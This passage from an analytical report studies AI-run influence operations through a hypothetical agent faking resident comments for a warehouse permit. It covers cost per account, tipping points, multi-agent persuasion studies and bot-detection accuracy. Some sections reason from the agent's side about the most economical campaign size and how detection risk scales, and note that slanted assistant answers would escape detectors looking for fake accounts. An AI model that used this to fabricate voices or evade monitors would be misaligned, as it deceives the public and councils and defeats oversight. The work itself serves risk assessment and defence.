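The two Iranian rows are the most informative because the same operators used both methods at about the same time. They used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen small and medium outlets, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT*. The comments got little engagement. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI also concluded from the campaigns it examined that placing stories in established media seems to have reached more people than running fake social media accounts.

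The Russian operation reached furthest and relied least on AI for its content. It ran a research centre in Latin America whose local employees didn't know whom they were working for and wrote most of its original material. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to report to their superiors. They drew a political response in Poland with one well-placed deception rather than thousands of accounts. They said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. One such event did take place, a Polish news outlet covered it, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

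The evidence has weaknesses. OpenAI sees only operations that used its models and that it caught. The Breakout Scale measures how far a story spreads, and a story can spread widely without changing anyone's mind. The operators' own reports are even less reliable, because the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. But these weaknesses don't explain why comments did so much worse than articles within a single operation, and a bias toward exaggeration would make the modest results look better than they were.

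Fraud may be an exception to the disappointing record. The romance scam mentioned above used paid advertisements to find men in Indonesia and dealt with hundreds of targets at a time. Its operators claimed to take in thousands of dollars a day, though investigators couldn't verify this. A scammer profits from each victim separately, so cheap labour increases returns much more directly than it does when the aim is to shift public opinion. But the method doesn't transfer easily to officials. Another operation used ChatGPT to draft consulting invitations to US state officials and policy professionals, and there was no evidence that any of them engaged.

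### Why extra reach gets harder to find

In the first table, every account was assumed to reach 20 new people. In a real town, different accounts soon reach the same people. Suppose 500 residents read the online groups and each account reaches a random 20 of them. Set-up still costs $50, and each account still costs $1.

| Accounts | Different people reached | Average cost per person | New people from the last account | Cost of each of those new people |
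|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | $2.55 | 20 | $0.05, not counting set-up |
| 10 | 168 | $0.36 | 14 | $0.07 |
| 40 | 402 | $0.22 | 4 | $0.25 |
| 100 | 492 | $0.31 | 0.35 | $2.85 |

The average cost per person is lowest at just under 40 accounts and then rises. At the hundredth account, each new resident costs $2.85 to reach, 57 times the cost of each of the first account's readers, excluding set-up. If AI reduces the set-up cost to $5, the average is lowest at about 14 accounts. Cheaper set-up therefore makes the most economical campaign smaller, which is the opposite of what people usually expect from AI. The best size for the agent may differ from the most economical one, because the agent should keep adding accounts as long as a new reader is worth more than the cost in the last column.

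Besides overlap, a larger campaign faces competition from other people for limited attention. In the last month of the 2016 campaign, the feeds of users in Eady and colleagues' sample contained an average of 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, 106 from national news media, and 35 from politicians. Doubling the Russian total would have raised its share of these posts from about 3% to 5%.

The easiest people to reach also tend to be those who already agree. Strong Republicans were exposed to about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, and most of those Republicans were going to vote for Trump anyway. The town residents who read everything about the warehouse probably have firm views on it.

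The uneven record provides one argument for a larger campaign. If a few accounts produce nearly all the reach and nobody can predict which, running more accounts raises the chance of including a successful one. This argument is weaker when success is predictable, as it was in the Rybar case, where the operator could have checked the follower counts beforehand. An operator who did so would use the one large account and skip the other five.

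A campaign can also reach people cheaply without influencing them cheaply. At the effect of 0.04 percentage points per person estimated from Chen and colleagues' advertisements, reaching all 500 residents would change 0.2 minds on average. For the consultation, reach is the wrong measure because the same council reads every comment. Adding 99 comments to the first reaches nobody new, and helps only if councillors are swayed by the number of people who seem to agree.

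### Models that already have an audience

An AI model that many people use doesn't face most of these costs. It needs no fake accounts, its users come to it, and many of them already trust its answers. Each conversation is private, so its answers don't compete with a hundred news posts in a feed, and reaching one more user doesn't require reaching others again. Slanting an answer that the model was going to give anyway adds almost nothing to either F or c in the formula.

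Effects too weak to justify building a campaign could still matter if an assistant is already widely used. Suppose it has 100 million weekly users, 1% of them ask about a referendum, and slanted answers change the minds of 1% of those who ask. The assistant would change 10,000 minds in a week. Such a system has no need to respond to weak returns by building something larger, because it already has a large audience. Its slanted answers would also fit the definition of a coordinated campaign, since many conversations would serve one end while each user saw only an ordinary answer.

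There is some evidence that this channel can carry propaganda, though in this case an outside operator supplied it and the models weren't pursuing a goal of their own. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, audited ten leading AI tools and found that they repeated false claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network 33% of the time. This shows that someone can get false claims in front of a model's users without opening an account on the model's platform. The 33% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users ask about those claims or whether they believe the answers.

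This kind of reach is also limited because a model can slant only the conversations that people start. It could influence a referendum much more than a decision about a warehouse that five residents might ask about. The developer's agent is also one running copy of a model, and it can't control what other copies tell other people. For millions of conversations to advance the same goal, all the copies would need to have that goal, for instance from training or from a change to the instructions they all receive. They wouldn't necessarily have to communicate, since copies of one model tend to answer the same question in similar ways. An assessor who looks for purchases of fake accounts would find nothing, and would need to compare the model's answers across many conversations instead.

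## Whether opinion tips once enough voices agree

If councillors or residents care how many people seem to agree, the permit campaign may have a tipping point, the share of people or voices past which a change spreads by itself. A campaign that reached it would gain far more than its accounts could gain by acting separately, but one that fell just short would gain almost nothing.

### Thresholds and cascades

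Some choices become more attractive as other people make them. A telephone, for example, gets more useful to its owner with every friend who buys one. Economists call this a network effect. In 1985, Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro analysed how it shapes competition between firms. In 1989, Brian Arthur showed that when two competing technologies benefit from it, small early accidents can decide which one takes over, even if the other would have served people better.

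Speaking up in public can work the same way. Suppose a resident likes the warehouse but expects trouble with her neighbours for saying so. She will comment once

number of other supporters ≥ (cost of speaking − private benefit) / relief from each supporter

If speaking up causes a resident 10 units of discomfort and brings her 4 units of satisfaction, and each other supporter removes half a unit of discomfort, she waits for 12 others. Fake residents count toward the 12 as long as she believes they are real.

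Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, worked out what happens when people differ in how many others must act before they join in (their threshold). In the best-known example, 100 people stand in a square where a riot might start. One of them will riot alone (a threshold of 0), one will join after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins, then the third, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins.

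The general rule is r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the share of the crowd that has joined by step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The crowd stops growing when F(r) = r.

Believable fake accounts raise the number of people who seem to have joined, so they can keep a crowd growing when too few real people have joined to meet the next person's threshold. The table applies this to four invented towns, each with 100 residents who might write in to support the warehouse.

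| Residents' thresholds | Real comments with no fakes | With 1 fake | With 10 | With 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, with the 1 changed to a 2 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One resident at 0, the rest at 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| One resident at 0, the rest unmoved by numbers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third town is the only one where a large campaign succeeds and small ones fail, and 49 accounts would do as well there as 100. In the second town, a single account is enough. So a tipping point favours large campaigns only if the gap in the thresholds is wide, and it can just as easily make a small attempt very effective.

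### Hearing it from several people

*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) distinguishes hearing something many times from hearing it from many people. A football score or a cold can spread from one source. If each exposure passes it on with probability P, the probability that it spreads after E exposures is 1 − (1 − P)^E, even if they all come from the same person. A complex contagion, such as joining a risky protest or believing a bizarre story, needs two or more sources, so a hundred messages from one source are not enough.

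An earlier result about reach reverses if residents have to hear from two or three accounts before they take notice. The count is then very different, even with the same 500 readers and random audiences of 20.

| Accounts | Residents who see at least 1 | At least 2 | At least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 168 | 29 | 3 |
| 40 | 402 | 240 | 107 |
| 100 | 492 | 456 | 384 |

When residents need only one source, the yield per account falls from 20 residents to about 5 as accounts are added. When they need three, it rises from 0.3 residents per account at 10 accounts to 2.7 at 40 and 3.8 at 100. Returns can therefore increase without any cascade when people need several sources. Overlap between audiences was wasteful when the aim was reach, but this campaign depends on it because the same resident has to hear from several sources.

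Whether fake accounts can stand in for real people depends on why someone needs several sources. Centola and Macy give four reasons. Joining may get easier or more useful as others join, which is the network effect again. A surprising claim becomes more credible when different people repeat it. Acting becomes more legitimate when others have acted, especially close friends. And excitement spreads in a gathering. Fake strangers can imitate different people repeating a claim fairly well, but they are poor substitutes for close friends or a crowd in the street. Centola and Macy add that people want more confirmation when a story comes from someone socially distant.

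Their simulations also suggest that complex contagions don't spread easily between communities joined by only a few ties. But *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) finds that isolated long-distance ties speed up the spread of a behaviour if people sometimes adopt it before reaching their threshold. The theory therefore leaves unclear how well a contested view spreads through scattered strangers.

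### Committed minorities

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) provides the best experimental evidence for a tipping point. The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, and both partners named a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only the choices made in their own pairs, but every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different one.

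In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the population, on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25–31%, most of the others adopted it. The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the minority that failed.

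A quarter of a group can get the other three-quarters to switch because people respond to what they have recently seen, which varies by chance. Participants behaved roughly as if they remembered their last dozen partners and chose the name most likely to match the next one. If 15% of a group always uses the new name and everyone else uses the old one, the chance that at least seven of someone's last 12 partners used the new name is about 0.07%. If 25% always uses it, the chance is 1.4%, about 20 times as high. Each person who switches makes others see the new name more often, and above the tipping point people switch to it faster than they switch back.

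There is little reason to expect the same 25% share to apply to the permit. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal value, and the share is lower in their model when people have shorter memories. If 25% did apply, the size of the community would matter as much as the size of the campaign. Ten fake accounts in an online group with 30 real members make up 25% of the voices. A hundred fake accounts among 500 real residents make up 17%, which is less than the largest minority that failed.

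Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with language models in place of people. Most populations had 24 agents, and each agent could see its last five rounds. An agent gained 100 points for matching its partner and lost 50 for a mismatch. Once a population had settled on one of two letters, the researchers added agents that always chose the other.

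The minority needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% in one population of Llama 3 agents to 67% in one of Llama 2 agents. It depended on the model and on which letter the population had settled on, because repeated play led the models to favour one letter, even when single agents had shown no preference at the start. In one case the population abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and Ashery and colleagues don't treat them as stand-ins for people. The result applies more directly if the target is itself a group of AI agents, such as several assistants that sort consultation responses and can see each other's judgements. Someone who tested one assistant alone could badly misjudge how easily the group would tip.

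### One AI persuader against several

Neither game involves persuasion, since nobody argues that one name is better. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the permit case. Its 94 participants discussed two social issues with one, three or five AI agents. The arguments were the same in every condition, and only the number of agents presenting them changed.

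When the agents disagreed with the participant, three agents moved opinion 0.51 points toward their side on a six-point scale, while a single agent moved it 0.16 points away from its side. Five agents produced no further shift, and more people in that condition rejected the arguments and moved away. When Song and colleagues analysed the two topics separately, the advantage of three agents over one was statistically significant for only one topic. With about 30 people per condition, the study is too small to show that the effect peaks at three, but its results don't support the idea that the effect keeps growing as agents are added.

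Participants felt more pressure to agree with larger groups, though they didn't find them more informative. One person reported pressure with a single agent, four with three agents and six with five. Some described feeling left out, although they knew the others were AI. This is surprising because several agents running on the same model provide no independent confirmation. The pressure may be weaker for someone who isn't in a group chat with the others, such as a councillor reading a stack of comments.

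*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) kept the number of agents at three and varied how far they agreed. The 127 participants discussed one factual question and one question of values over four rounds. On the factual question, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them from the start. On the question of values, the differences between conditions were smaller and less consistent. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often inferred that the agents were working together, and held to their original view more firmly.

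Seeing another listener change its mind may also make people easier to persuade. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), a second agent listened to the persuasive argument alongside the participant. People changed their attitudes more when that agent accepted the argument partway through than when it stayed unpersuaded. The jump came in the third turn, just as the agent accepted the argument. But because the comparison was with an agent that visibly disagreed, some of the difference could be due to its dissent making the argument less persuasive.

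If these results carry over to the permit, apparent agreement would sway residents more on claims they can't easily check, such as how many lorries the warehouse would bring, than on whether the town should put up with them. In a real consultation, the fake residents could not make the comments unanimous, because real opponents would be commenting too.

### A simulated influence operation

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of a whole campaign on a social network. Ten operator agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag to 40 agents playing ordinary users, half of whom leaned toward the candidate's side. All 50 ran on the same model. The researchers compared operators that shared only a goal, operators that also knew who their teammates were, and operators that met every five steps to agree on a strategy.

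| What ordinary users did | Shared goal only | Knew their teammates | Agreed a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-shares per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Average size of the cascade a post set off | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |
| Diversity of the audience (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Coordination raised re-shares by 59% with no added accounts, and more than half of that gain came from knowing who the teammates were. The number of accounts is therefore an incomplete measure of a campaign's size, because ten accounts that support each other can achieve more than ten that don't. The operators got more re-shares from a similar audience without reaching a broader one. Users who already leaned toward the operators' view adopted the hashtag almost at once, while others needed many more exposures.

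The simulation can't show whether a campaign of 100 accounts would have more than ten times the effect of one with ten, because Orlando and colleagues never varied the number of operators. Operators also made up a fifth of the population, far more than in any real national campaign. The researchers ran each set-up only three times, and they point out that using a hashtag doesn't mean endorsing the cause. The experiment provides evidence about the value of coordination, but someone would need to repeat it with different numbers of operators to provide much evidence about tipping points.

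### The swarm argument

In a paper published in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their wording, adapt to reactions as they happen, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Their central claim is that a swarm could manufacture consensus by placing the same view in many separate communities and adding likes to make it look popular. People who believed it would then pass it on.

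The paper distinguishes established trends from projections. Schroeder and colleagues treat the following as having already happened:

- Language models have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings.
- Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States.
- Pro-Kremlin sites have published material that seems intended for the programs that collect training data for AI models.

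They argue that the routes from swarms to political harm are more likely where platforms reward coordinated messages and engagement of any kind, and less likely if people move to smaller communities or rely more on verified outlets. They also describe running millions of small experiments on audiences, and tipping a community's norms, as things swarms could do.

The *Science* paper cites the experiment with face names for its claim about tipping norms, and the one with language models for the possibility that societies of AI agents might suddenly change their own norms. Andrea Baronchelli is an author of all three papers. That is no reason to doubt any of them, but together they are weaker evidence than the same conclusion reached by three independent teams.

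The argument is strongest on independence, as a short calculation shows. Suppose a genuine resident has a 60% chance of supporting a warehouse that would be good for the town and a 40% chance of supporting a bad one. A reader starts out undecided and sees only supportive comments. The table gives her resulting confidence that the warehouse is good.

| Supportive comments, no objections | 1 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
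|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is sure the writers are independent | 60% | 84% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| She gives a 5% chance that one campaign wrote them all | 59% | 70% | 53% | 50% |

A trusting reader is almost certain after ten comments, which is why faking independence is so much more effective than repeating a message. Very little suspicion is enough to undo this. The suspicious reader finds four comments more persuasive than ten, and she learns nothing from a hundred, because a hundred real residents would almost never agree so completely and a campaign easily could. Some real objections among the comments would make the support look less suspicious. Actual readers don't do this arithmetic, and the participants who felt pressure from openly artificial agents were giving weight to voices that weren't independent. Still, Schroeder and colleagues report growing public scepticism toward unverified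 content. As it spreads, more readers will respond like the suspicious reader in the second row, and very large campaigns will lose the most influence.

### From naming faces to a disputed permit

Participants in the naming game had no reason to prefer one name to another, and they lost money whenever they failed to match. A resident whose street would carry the lorries has a strong reason to oppose the warehouse, and nobody pays her to agree with strangers. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that emotional commitment to an established behaviour can add resistance, though their model suggests that a bias toward the old convention raises the tipping point only slightly. But someone with that bias is still trying to match a partner, so the model doesn't represent a person who would rather disagree with everyone than accept the warehouse.

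The agent also can't see people's thresholds, and small differences in them can change the outcome drastically. In another of Granovetter's examples, the thresholds in a crowd of 100 follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people riot if the standard deviation is just under 12.2, and nearly everyone does if it is just over. Even an agent that knew the average threshold in a town couldn't tell which outcome to expect. Chance matters too, because if each crowd of 100 is drawn at random from a city whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, the riot ends with one rioter or none 51% of the time.

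In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) showed that part of this fragility comes from assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. They replaced the strict rule with a probability of joining that rises smoothly as the crowd approaches a person's threshold. With one of their settings, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees one rioter has a 45% chance of joining at each step, so a narrow gap rarely stops the crowd for long. They found that a little individual randomness made outcomes more predictable and could start a cascade in a group with no instigator. Both findings reduce the value of a fake account, because real people will often close a narrow gap without help. Wide gaps would still take a large campaign to cross.

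Real-world estimates don't narrow the range much. Ashery and colleagues cite studies that put the critical share at 30–40% for gender conventions in company leadership, and others in which minorities as small as 0.3% set off substantial linguistic and social change. A planner who doesn't know where in that range the tipping point lies can't tell whether getting the permit would take two fake residents or several hundred.

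Opponents also have thresholds for taking action. In the naming experiment, no participant had committed to defending the old name, whereas a dispute over a warehouse usually has an organised side against it. A sudden run of supportive comments could persuade worried residents to write in. If 100 fake comments bring out 30 real objectors, the council hears from 30 people who, unlike the fake residents, can attend the meeting, answer questions and vote in the next local election. Deception does have some advantages. Schroeder and colleagues argue that honest groups can't answer a malicious swarm with one of their own, because they won't impersonate people or exploit their fears, and because platforms often reward outrage over civility. But that argument is about attention on social media, and it carries less weight in a formal consultation.

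### Which targets could tip

A tipping point is most plausible where people gain by doing what others do and care less about which option wins. Examples include naming conventions, hashtags and the choice of which app a group of friends uses. A campaign that supplied the first few users of a messaging service could start growth that continued without the campaign.

A tipping point is also plausible where many people already agree in private but are waiting for others to go first, as with protests and unpopular opinions. The petition experiments described earlier fit this pattern, since the AI increased signing mostly among people who already supported the cause. If a few hundred residents of the town quietly favour the warehouse, a handful of early comments could prompt them to speak up.

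Some rules create a tipping point directly. If a council must hold a debate once a petition has 500 signatures, the 500th is worth more than the 499 before it. The agent can read this threshold in the rules, so the uncertainty above doesn't apply, and an assessor should look for such rules first.

Opinion is much less likely to tip where the decision depends on evidence or duty, as it does for the planning officer and the flood plain. It is also much less likely to tip among voters with settled loyalties, who vote in secret and gain nothing by matching their neighbours, and among residents with a direct stake in the outcome.

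The council could be either kind of target. Councillors who read the comments for planning arguments will learn nothing from the fortieth version of the same point. Those who mainly want to avoid a public row may well have a threshold, perhaps the number of supporters that would let them say the town was divided. But councillors also talk to residents and will notice if none of a hundred supporters ever comes to a meeting.

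## Estimating how the risk of being caught grows with size

A hundred supporters who never attend a meeting could give a campaign away, and so could an address that doesn't exist or a phrase that two comments share. The simplest estimate of the total risk treats the accounts as independent. Let q be each account's detection rate, its chance of exposing the whole effort. One account escapes notice with probability 1 − q, and all n accounts escape with probability (1 − q)^n, so:

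chance of being caught = 1 − (1 − q)^n

| Detection rate per account | 1 account | 10 accounts | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |

The detection rate, q, depends on how thoroughly comments are checked. If the council's clerk checks one comment in a hundred against the electoral roll and never misses a fake, q is 1%. If the clerk checks one in ten, the risk of being caught is 10% for one account, 65% for ten and almost 100% for a hundred.

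At a detection rate of 0.1% per account, risk grows nearly in proportion to the number of accounts. At 1%, growth slows as the campaign gets larger. The first account adds 1 percentage point of risk and the hundredth adds only 0.37, because the hundredth matters only if none of the other 99 has already exposed the campaign. An agent that has accepted the 63% risk of running a hundred accounts therefore has little reason to stop there. Risk would have to rise faster than this formula implies to deter large campaigns more strongly than small ones.

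### Risk from comparing accounts

Coordination can make the risk of being caught rise faster with size, because people and software can compare accounts. A campaign with n accounts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare, which is 0 for one account, 45 for ten and 4,950 for a hundred. Suppose each account has a 0.1% chance of being detected on its own, and each pair adds an independent 0.01% chance that someone notices a suspicious similarity. The risk is then 1.4% for ten accounts and 45% for a hundred, so a campaign ten times as large is about thirty times as likely to be caught.

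That calculation probably overstates the effect. If one comment resembles a second and the second resembles a third, the first probably resembles the third too, so 4,950 pairs provide far fewer than 4,950 independent chances of discovery.

The best test of coordination detectors on AI-written campaigns is *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026). It took the posts of up to 195 real Telegram channels covering the Israel–Gaza and Iran–Israel conflicts and inserted invented campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels into the data, without posting anything on Telegram. The detectors scored each pair of channels by counting closely matching posts and adjusting for how much the two channels published. A channel's suspicion score was the sum of its five highest pair scores. In a campaign of five, each channel has only four partners, so at most four of those pair scores can come from within the campaign.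 In a campaign of more than six, extra partners raise a channel's score only if they match it more closely than the partners already counted.

Researchers usually rate a detector by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen fake account above a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Larger campaigns were easier to catch for a detector that compared wording, which scored 0.63 on a campaign of five channels and 0.86 or more on most campaigns of ten that promoted a distinctive story. But a detector that compared meaning found campaigns of 5, 10 and 20 equally well, as long as they pushed their message often.

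The coordination that makes a campaign effective can also make it easier to detect. In Orlando and colleagues' simulated operation, the campaign's hashtag spread faster when the agents knew more about their teammates and shared plans. Although no human had told the agents how to coordinate, their posts also became more alike and their re-sharing more synchronised, and detectors measure both of these similarities.

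### What defenders look for

*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) distinguishes three levels of detection: the account, its content and the whole campaign. Defenders examine an account's profile and age, check its text for traces of machine writing or contradictions, and search the campaign for dense clusters of connected accounts and bursts of simultaneous activity. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes tools that track an account's writing style over time, since a sudden change may mean that someone has sold or automated the account.

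According to *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), people recognise AI-written text only 50–52% of the time, barely better than chance, and coordinated influence becomes visible only when someone looks at many messages together. A councillor is therefore unlikely to notice anything odd about the writing in one fake comment, though she may well notice that nobody with the commenter's name lives on the street.

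Unlike a social media platform, an AI company can see the requests people make to its models. In the Rybar case, one prompt produced the tweets that six accounts later posted. A platform would have had to infer the connection by comparing the accounts, but the company could see it in its own records. Similarly, for anyone who can read the permit agent's logs, ten fake residents are no harder to spot than one, and one may be enough to expose the agent. But a company has these records only if the campaign uses its service.

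### How well current detectors work

Besides the Telegram experiment, two studies from 2026 measured how well single accounts can be detected. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, trained detectors on pairs of real and AI-written messages in 17 languages, then tested them on AI-run Twitter accounts from an earlier study. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, compared detection based on text with detection based on facts such as an account's age, follower count and profile completeness.

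| What the detector examined | What it had to find | AUC | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of one post | AI-written posts on Twitter | 0.72 | Trokhymovych and colleagues |
| Text of 20 posts per account | AI-run Twitter accounts | 0.97 | Trokhymovych and colleagues |
| Biography and one post | Twitter bots | 0.83 | Katyal |
| Account history | Twitter bots | 0.98 | Katyal |
| Similar meaning across channels | Campaigns that pushed their message often | 1.00 | Antonakaki and Ioannidis |
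| Similar meaning across channels | Two quieter campaigns | 0.87 and 0.94 | Antonakaki and Ioannidis |

The first two rows show that risk grows with activity as well as with the number of accounts. The permit agent posts one comment from each account, so a detector that judges each account by its text has as little text as possible to work with. A hundred comments contain plenty of text in total, but an investigator can pool them only after suspecting that they belong together.

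The strongest evidence about a single account is its history, which a consultation may not have. A form that asks only for a name and an email address doesn't collect follower counts or account creation dates. In Katyal's Twitter data, the bot accounts were on average about 1,000 days newer than the human accounts. When Katyal rewrote the bots' posts to look more like people's, the AUC of the detector based on text fell from 0.84 to 0.79, while the detector based on account history was unaffected.

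A detector with a high AUC can also raise many false alarms. For the quietest Telegram campaign, the AUC was 0.87, but on average fewer than one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. To catch 80% of the campaign's channels, the detector had to flag 16.6% of the innocent ones, compared with at most 0.3% for the more active campaigns. At the 16.6% rate, a council that received 300 genuine comments and 10 fake ones would flag about 50 genuine comments to catch 8 fakes.

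Katyal's results have a similar problem when bots are rare. The history detector found 89% of the bots, and 93% of the accounts it flagged were bots. But 43% of the accounts in the data were bots. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of real people. At that rate, if only 5% of accounts were bots, about half of those it flagged would be real people, so an investigator would still need other evidence before accusing anyone.

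The false alarms are also uneven across groups. In the quietest Telegram campaign, the detector wrongly flagged 30% of the channels on alternative geopolitics and none of the eight Israeli channels. Some of these groups are small, but Antonakaki and Ioannidis plausibly attribute the difference to channels resembling each other when they relay the same sources. The equivalent in the permit case would be a residents' association whose members all adapt the same template letter. A similarity detector could easily mistake them for a campaign, even though they are real people coordinating openly.

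### Why those scores may be too high

All of these results probably overstate how well detectors would work today. The Twitter bots in the first two rows of the table had revealed themselves in their own posts, and researchers collected them before AI writing reached its current quality. Newer models are likely to be harder to catch. The best detector that Trokhymovych and colleagues built did almost as well on a much larger model's text as on a small model's, with an AUC of 0.96 instead of 0.98, but the AUC of a detector trained on an older dataset fell from 0.81 to 0.60. Katyal's data are also old, with account ages calculated as of January 2018.

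The usual way of testing detectors makes this worse. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* explains that researchers often split one dataset at random into training and test data, which inflates the scores. It recommends training on past data and testing on current data, or training on one platform and testing on another, and warns that detectors often fail as bots' personas change. *Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia and colleagues, 2025) points out that operators also adapt after learning how investigators found earlier campaigns. A detection rate measured last year may therefore be too high for this year.

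The most worrying result comes from a simulation in which Antonakaki and Ioannidis had one language model write the posts of all the ordinary channels. By the detector's own measure, those posts were about 40 times as similar across channels as real ones. The detector had found the same campaign perfectly among real channels, but here it scored only about 0.6. Part of the drop came from the campaign channels publishing more ordinary posts than in the first test, but the researchers attribute most of it to the similarity of the ordinary channels' posts. If half the town's real residents ask a chatbot to draft their comments, similar writing will no longer be good evidence of a campaign.

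The Telegram campaigns were invented for the experiment and ran for two weeks on new channels. Real operators can adapt, but they can also make mistakes that the experiment left out, so it is hard to judge whether the remaining error makes the estimate too high or too low.

### Risk over time

The longer a campaign runs, the more chances people have to discover it. If q is the chance of exposure per account per week, a campaign of n accounts that lasts t weeks has a risk of 1 − (1 − q)^(nt). Ten accounts active for ten weeks are then as risky as a hundred accounts active for one week.

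The best-known model of this kind concerns people keeping secrets. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumed that any leak by any member exposes a conspiracy. If N people each have a yearly chance p of leaking, the probability of exposure after t years is:

L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes estimated p from three exposed cases: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and an FBI scandal over forensic evidence. The lowest estimate was about 4 leaks per million people per year. At that rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5% risk of exposure, about 1,250 for ten years, and 125 for a century. The limit is always about 12,500 person-years, so doubling the duration roughly halves the number of people who can be involved.

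*Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, pointed out that Grimes's equation is wrong when the number of conspirators changes over time. The equation produced curves in which the cumulative chance of exposure falls as members die, but nobody can make a conspiracy secret again, as Robbins (2017) put it in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*. Grimes accepted the point, and the journal's editor replied that the results for groups of constant size still stood. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) fixed the equation by adding up the risk over time, but kept the same estimate of p.

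Grimes's estimate of the leak rate per person is the bigger problem. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees as conspirators, but Robbins says perhaps only a few hundred, or even tens, knew about the programme. Counting too many people makes the leak rate too low. Using only exposed conspiracies makes it too high, because it leaves out every group that kept its secret. Grimes thought the first bias was larger, but three cases are too few to show that. The FBI case alone gives a leak rate 60 times as high as the one Grimes used, which lowers the five-year limit from about 2,500 people to 42.

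Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, adds that the three cases differ too much to support a common rate. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, while revealing PRISM took exceptional planning and personal risk. Hagen also cites an earlier critic's observation that the people who exposed the three cases had not taken part in them, so the cases don't measure how often conspirators leak.

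Grimes's rate therefore doesn't apply to fake accounts, which can't confess out of guilt or confide in friends. Removing human operators removes one of the main ways large secret efforts have been exposed. But the general form of the model still applies, because a permit consultation also leaves comments on file that anyone can check later.

### When one discovery exposes every copy

So far, the formula has assumed that one exposed account exposes the whole effort. Under that assumption, an agent running 100 accounts, each with a 1% chance of being detected, has a 63% chance of losing all of them. If investigators can remove accounts only one at a time, the agent loses one account on average and the campaign continues.

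Running every account on the same model can provide that link. A developer that finds one fake comment in its records can search for similar requests, and a shared quirk of style can lead investigators from one account to the rest. Some causes of exposure can also affect any campaign that uses the model, whatever its size. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the developer audits the agent's logs, on top of a 0.1% chance of detection for each account. The total risk is 5.1% for one account, 6% for ten and 14% for a hundred. The audit risk makes small campaigns much riskier, but makes large ones look relatively better. A hundred accounts are now less than three times as risky as one, compared with 95 times when each account's risk is independent. The shared risk works like a set-up cost, because the agent has to accept it before posting anything and each extra account adds little more risk.

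Copies of a model also face the consequences of each other's small attempts, unlike unrelated people. Suppose the same agent works for developers in 1,000 towns and posts one fake comment in each, with a 0.1% chance of detection per comment. The chance that at least one is detected is 63%. If that happens, the company that makes the model can examine the other 999 and change the model so that no copy does it again.

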